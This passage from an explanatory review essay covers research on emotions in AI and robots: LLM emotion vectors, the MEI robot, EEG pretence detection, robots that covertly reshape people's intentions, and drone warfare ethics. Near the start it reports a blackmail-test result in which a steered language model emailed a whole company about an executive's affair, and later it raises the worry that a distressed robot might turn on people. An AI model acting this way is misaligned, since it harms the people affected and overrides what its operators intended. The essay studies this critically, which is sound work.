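In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, the "desperate" vector became active during a long coding session as the model noted how much of its token budget (the amount of text it could process) it had used. This comes close to a response to the model's own circumstances, but a learned concept of desperation could also explain it, since people often write about running out of time or money. The emotions of Singh, Jha and Nair's robot are more directly connected to its circumstances because they depend on what happens to it.

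None of this work establishes that a machine feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply subjective experience. *Computational Modeling of Emotion* (Reisenzein et al., 2013), which Hudlicka co-wrote, likewise doesn't claim that existing artificial agents consciously feel their emotions.

The language-model research weakens one practical argument for designing emotions by hand. A model trained on a huge amount of text can respond to Maya's spilled coffee without a programmer listing every relevant fact. However, designers give up some control. The delivery robot's designer can look up the threshold for a detour and change it. But when Sofroniew and colleagues strongly suppressed calm in the blackmail test, the model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair instead.

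The research provides less evidence about which theory of human emotion is correct. The two main dimensions of the vectors roughly matched people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66. Some of the hand-designed models in Bosse and colleagues' volume use the same dimensions. But the language model learned from human writing, which already reflects how people think about emotions, so the match isn't independent evidence that the theory behind those models is right.

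## What does the book say about robots and the people who deal with them?

A robot can have well-designed internal states and still be unpleasant to deal with. Lindblom and Alenljung's chapter is about user experience, meaning everything a person feels as a result of using a product, including how they remember it afterwards. They argue that a robot's body is crucial to this experience because people think and feel through their own bodies and are experts at dealing with other people face to face.

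A robot also shares physical space with its user, so the two have to coordinate their movements as they happen. If the tray robot in the care home apologises in a warm voice but stops a few centimetres from a resident's knees, the resident may still feel trapped. Lindblom and Alenljung conclude that designers have to plan systematically for a good experience. For the tray robot, this would mean choosing its height, speed and stopping distance along with its words, and testing them with residents in the corridor.

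Some of the evidence comes from studies of on-screen characters, which *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews. In one controlled study, participants strongly preferred a virtual health counsellor with empathic expressions to a neutral or text-based version. In another, players found it odd when a character called MAX cheered for them after they beat it in a competitive game, although a MAX without emotions irritated them most. These studies show that expression matters and has to suit the occasion, but they can't show what a physical body adds.

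Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) came closer in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, a study of 163 people that compared two robots with very different bodies, Nao and Stretch. They also varied the robot's tone and whether it touched the patient. Participants preferred touch that served a physical task to touch meant as comfort, so designers shouldn't assume that a robot should pat someone's arm just because it can. But the participants were recruited by crowdsourcing, so they probably judged the touches without feeling them.

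Language models have made it much easier to give a robot kind words, but Lim and Yalçin note that processing delays and hardware limits still make it hard for robots to coordinate their timing with people. A sympathetic sentence loses much of its value if the robot says it three seconds late and has kept moving in the meantime.

### A robot that learns from baby talk

Lim and Okuno's robot MEI ("multimodal emotional intelligence") has two basic bodily conditions. A low battery or an overheated motor counts as distress, and having everything within its normal range counts as "flourishing".

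Caregivers talk to MEI in motherese, the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies. The robot records the speech's speed, intensity, irregularity and extent (roughly, how widely the voice ranges). The same four qualities can describe a gesture or a walk, so MEI can synchronise its own voice and movements with the caregiver's. It then links the caregiver's patterns to its own bodily condition at the time, and these links form clusters.

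To take some invented numbers, suppose that comforting speech, which MEI hears when its battery is low, averages 0.2 for speed, 0.3 for intensity, 0.2 for irregularity and 0.3 for extent. Praise, which it hears when all is well, averages 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. A stranger then speaks with values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distances from the two clusters are:

Comfort: √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17

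Praise: √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.84

The voice is much closer to comfort, so the robot associates it with distress. MEI works similarly but uses statistical models instead of this simple distance.

In the handbook, Lim and Okuno report that the clusters resembled adult happiness and sadness. In a companion article on the same robot, they report that after its time with caregivers, MEI associated new happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and sad voices with distress 84% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50% if MEI was choosing between only those two conditions. A robot trained on the calls adults use to get a baby's attention could also recognise fear in adult voices.

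In *The MEI Robot*, Lim and Okuno (2014) found that MEI's model, trained only on voices, could recognise happiness, sadness and fear in the way people walked. When MEI spoke, gestured and walked, people reliably recognised the happiness and sadness it expressed.

Lim and Okuno consider their results evidence for social constructivism, the theory that people learn emotional behaviour through experience and aren't born with it. The results do show that a fairly simple learner can get from baby talk to adult emotions without a built-in list of emotional voices. But the researchers themselves decided which bodily conditions were bad and chose the four qualities in advance. Lim, Ogata and Okuno had already found in *Towards expressive musical robots* that these qualities could convey four emotions at better than chance.

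The caregivers' speech is another difficulty. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), Lim explains that comforting speech sounds like sadness and praise sounds like happiness. A learner that groups such speech will therefore form clusters resembling adult sadness and happiness, whether the adults learned those tones or were born with them. The experiment is thus compatible with the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that there are six basic emotions with a biological origin.

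In Lim's article, a robot whose caregivers comforted it when it was in distress later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements. If they scolded it instead, it later expressed distress aggressively, in a way that looked like anger. The robot's upbringing determined how it expressed distress, but only because Lim had built a robot whose expressions could change. The result doesn't show whether babies are equally flexible.

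Lim cites research on people who grew up in Eastern European orphanages with little attention from caregivers. They later had trouble matching faces to happy, sad and frightening situations, but could match angry faces. This suggests that experience matters a lot for some emotions and less for others, which is a weaker claim than constructivists make.

Lim is also cautious about whether MEI feels anything. She and Yalçin call it a "basic version" of a feeling robot, and they doubt that a fixed table of bad conditions and matching reactions would amount to feeling. They ask whether anyone should build a robot that really feels distress. Building one might mean inflicting pain on it, and a robot that wanted to end its pain might turn against whatever caused the pain, including the people who came to it for sympathy.

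### Detecting pretence from brain signals

MEI treats a sad voice as a sign of real sadness. Kar, Konar and Chakraborty want a machine to detect when someone is faking an emotion, and they use EEG because people find it hard to control their brain signals.

They train a neural network on genuine emotions only. From activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the network predicts activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement. It then uses the motor activity to predict the person's facial features, and the facial features to predict the prefrontal activity. If this last prediction is close enough to the recorded activity, the program classes the emotion as genuine, and otherwise as pretence.

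In their abstract in Vallverdú's handbook, Kar and colleagues report accuracies of up to 88% for genuine positive emotions and 72% for pretended ones. For negative emotions, the figures are 76% and 64%. They suggest using the method to detect "criminals, frauds and anti-socials".

Suppose an insurance company tests 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are pretending, and the figures hold as rates for each group. For positive emotions, the program would flag 36 of the 50 pretenders (72%) and wrongly flag 114 of the 950 others (12%).

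| | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretenders flagged, out of 50 | 36 | 32 |
| Genuine people flagged, out of 950 | 114 | 228 |
| Share of flagged people who are pretending | 24% | 12% |

About three in four of the flagged customers would not be pretending. The share rises to nearly nine in ten for negative emotions, and a fraud investigation is more likely to involve fear than joy. These are Kar and colleagues' best figures, and they come from people in their twenties.

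Another weakness of the method is that the network learns only what genuine emotion looks like. Anything unfamiliar, such as an older person's brain activity or a badly fitted electrode, could increase the prediction error and make an honest person seem to be faking.

Even a perfect test of pretence wouldn't detect fraud. By Kar and colleagues' definition, a customer who hides his nerves behind a polite smile is pretending, even if his claim is honest, while a swindler who is delighted with his new car is not.

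Later work hasn't turned the idea into an established technique. *Discrimination of Genuine and Acted Emotional Expressions Using EEG Signal* (2020), published six years after the handbook, still describes itself as "one of the first studies" of the problem. Alex's 2019 thesis, *Discrimination between genuine and acted expressions using EEG signals and machine learning*, had the gentler aim of measuring happiness objectively, in line with a national happiness programme in the United Arab Emirates.

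Emotion recognition in general also has trouble with differences between people. Lim's Robohub article cites a study in which Asian Canadians preferred smiles of 20 to 60% intensity, while European Canadians preferred 80 to 100%. A program trained on one group might classify the other's ordinary smile as half-hearted or forced.

European Union lawmakers gave similar reasons for restricting the technology in the AI Act. They cited its limited reliability and the way emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who scanned staff for fake loyalty would probably break this rule.

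The ban doesn't cover the insurance company's customers or police suspects. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk for these uses, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight from December 2027. It also requires organisations to tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them, except for some lawful uses in detecting and investigating crime. That exception could cover much of what Kar and colleagues had in mind.

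### Robots that change people's plans

Görür and Erkmen's robots read a person's emotions and try to change those emotions and the person's plans. Görür (2014) describes the system in detail in *Reshaping Human Intentions by Autonomous Sociable Robot Moves Through Intention Transients*, a master's thesis that Erkmen supervised.

The experiments took place in a room with a coffee table, a desk, a computer and a bookcase. One robot was a chair, and the other was a pair of steps for reaching the books. A ceiling camera tracked everyone's position, and a statistical model used a person's path to choose among four intentions: exploring the room, drinking coffee, taking a book and sitting at the desk. The system had learned these from 100 recorded paths that the experimenter had labelled. *Elastic Networks in Reshaping Human Intentions by Proactive Social Robot Moves* (Gorur and Erkmen, 2014) also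 uses the direction the person is heading.

The experimenter chooses a target, such as sitting at the desk. After about seven seconds of tracking, the system estimates what the person is doing and sends out a robot. The system sets the person's mood to "confident" if they approach the robot and "suspicious" if they stand still or walk elsewhere.

Görür chooses the robot's route with an elastic network, which works like a set of springs. The recorded paths pull on a movable point. The target pulls hardest at first, while the person's current and previous paths hold the point back. For a suspicious person, the target's pull fades five times as fast as the others. The point then settles on a familiar path near the person, and the robot follows that path to attract attention. For a confident person, the target continues to pull hardest, and the robot leads the way to it.

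Görür tested the complete system on two people. The first ignored the chair while he made coffee, then stepped back when it came towards him. He went to look at the books and tried to climb the steps while the chair kept competing for his attention. Eventually he examined it, followed it to the desk and sat down. The second was less wary, and used the steps to get a book and later sat on the chair to read it.

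Neither trial shows that the robots changed anyone's mind, though Görür counts both as successes. People with a coffee or a book often sit down anyway, and Görür didn't compare the results with a room where the furniture stayed still. The measure of mood is also crude. The man making coffee counted as suspicious because he took no interest in a chair, but he may just have wanted coffee.

Görür wanted natural reactions, so he didn't tell the participants that the room contained robots or that the robots would try to change their intentions. In a laboratory, the harm from this is small, and a researcher can explain everything afterwards. But Görür and Erkmen also suggest that such robots could lead passers-by into shops and create an intention to buy, and those customers would get no explanation.

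Shops already use music and window displays to influence people. A robot of this kind goes further because it responds to an individual's resistance. When it detects that a customer has turned away, it tries to gain their trust and then tries again to influence them. Customers might not trust the robot if they knew this, so the method could depend on their not knowing how it works.

Consent is less of a problem in some of the other uses that Görür and Erkmen propose. When a robot leads people out of a burning building, there is no time to ask for consent, but nearly everyone would agree with the robot's aim. A person with memory problems could agree in advance to a robot that reminds them of their own plans. Unlike a robot that serves a shopkeeper's goals, both of these would serve a goal that the person already has.

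A robot can also try to change someone's mood openly. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes one that helps parents and neurodivergent children when they get frustrated during a timed LEGO game. It talks to them and guides them through breathing exercises, and when nobody is upset, it closes its eyes as if falling asleep. A parent can refuse its suggestion to breathe deeply, but the man in Görür's room couldn't refuse in the same way because he didn't know what the chair was trying to do.

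### Remote warfare

Galliott's chapter on unmanned weapons begins with the just war tradition's rules for fighting, known as *jus in bello*. Discrimination requires soldiers to attack only military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians more than the military gain justifies.

Political and military leaders decide whether to go to war, but Galliott argues that restraint in the fighting depends mostly on individual soldiers. He quotes the writer Michael Ignatieff, who says the decisive restraint is the warrior's own idea of what is honourable. The same soldiers who kill also help the wounded on both sides, so they need compassion as well as discipline.

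Galliott thinks unmanned weapons weaken this restraint. Operators may disengage morally because a machine separates them from the killing, and they may become desensitised to what they see. Someone who would hesitate to shoot a man across a street might find it easier to press a button when the man appears as a grey shape on a screen.

Operators can suffer too, because they are present in two very different environments at once. They may take part in an air strike in the afternoon and collect their children from school an hour later. Galliott argues that this strain could lead to serious violations of the rules of war.

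These two concerns are hard to reconcile. Galliott defines moral desensitisation as something that can reduce or even eliminate an operator's stress, so a fully desensitised operator should suffer less. He could answer that the numbness lasts only for the shift and the distress comes later, or that operators vary in how they react. Either answer would need evidence from operators.

A stronger objection is that being on the battlefield also produces fear, anger and a desire for revenge, which can lead soldiers to commit atrocities. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that fails to stop, because waiting could get him killed. A remote operator risks only a machine by waiting, so he can take another minute to check for children in the back seat. To show that remote weapons make war less moral overall, Galliott would have to show that the loss of compassion does more harm than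 the loss of fear does good.

Distance also doesn't always hide the victims. Galliott himself notes that soldiers who use grenades or sniper rifles usually can't tell how badly they have wounded someone. An operator with a good camera may see the results more clearly than they do.

Galliott then considers whether automating part of the decision could reduce these problems. One possibility is an "ethical governor", software that changes or blocks lethal actions generated by an unmanned system. For example, if a drone's targeting program selected a truck beside a crowded market, the governor could cancel the strike or require a smaller weapon, however tired or numb the operator was.

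But the governor would depend on an estimate of how many civilians were nearby, and an error in that estimate could make it approve an unlawful strike. The governor might also worsen the disengagement that Galliott fears, since operators could assume that any strike the software allows must be acceptable. In *War 2.0*, a later article on the same problem, Galliott (2016) concludes that the only solution lies in the design of the technologies that stand between soldiers and their targets, and admits that this is "by no means an easy task".
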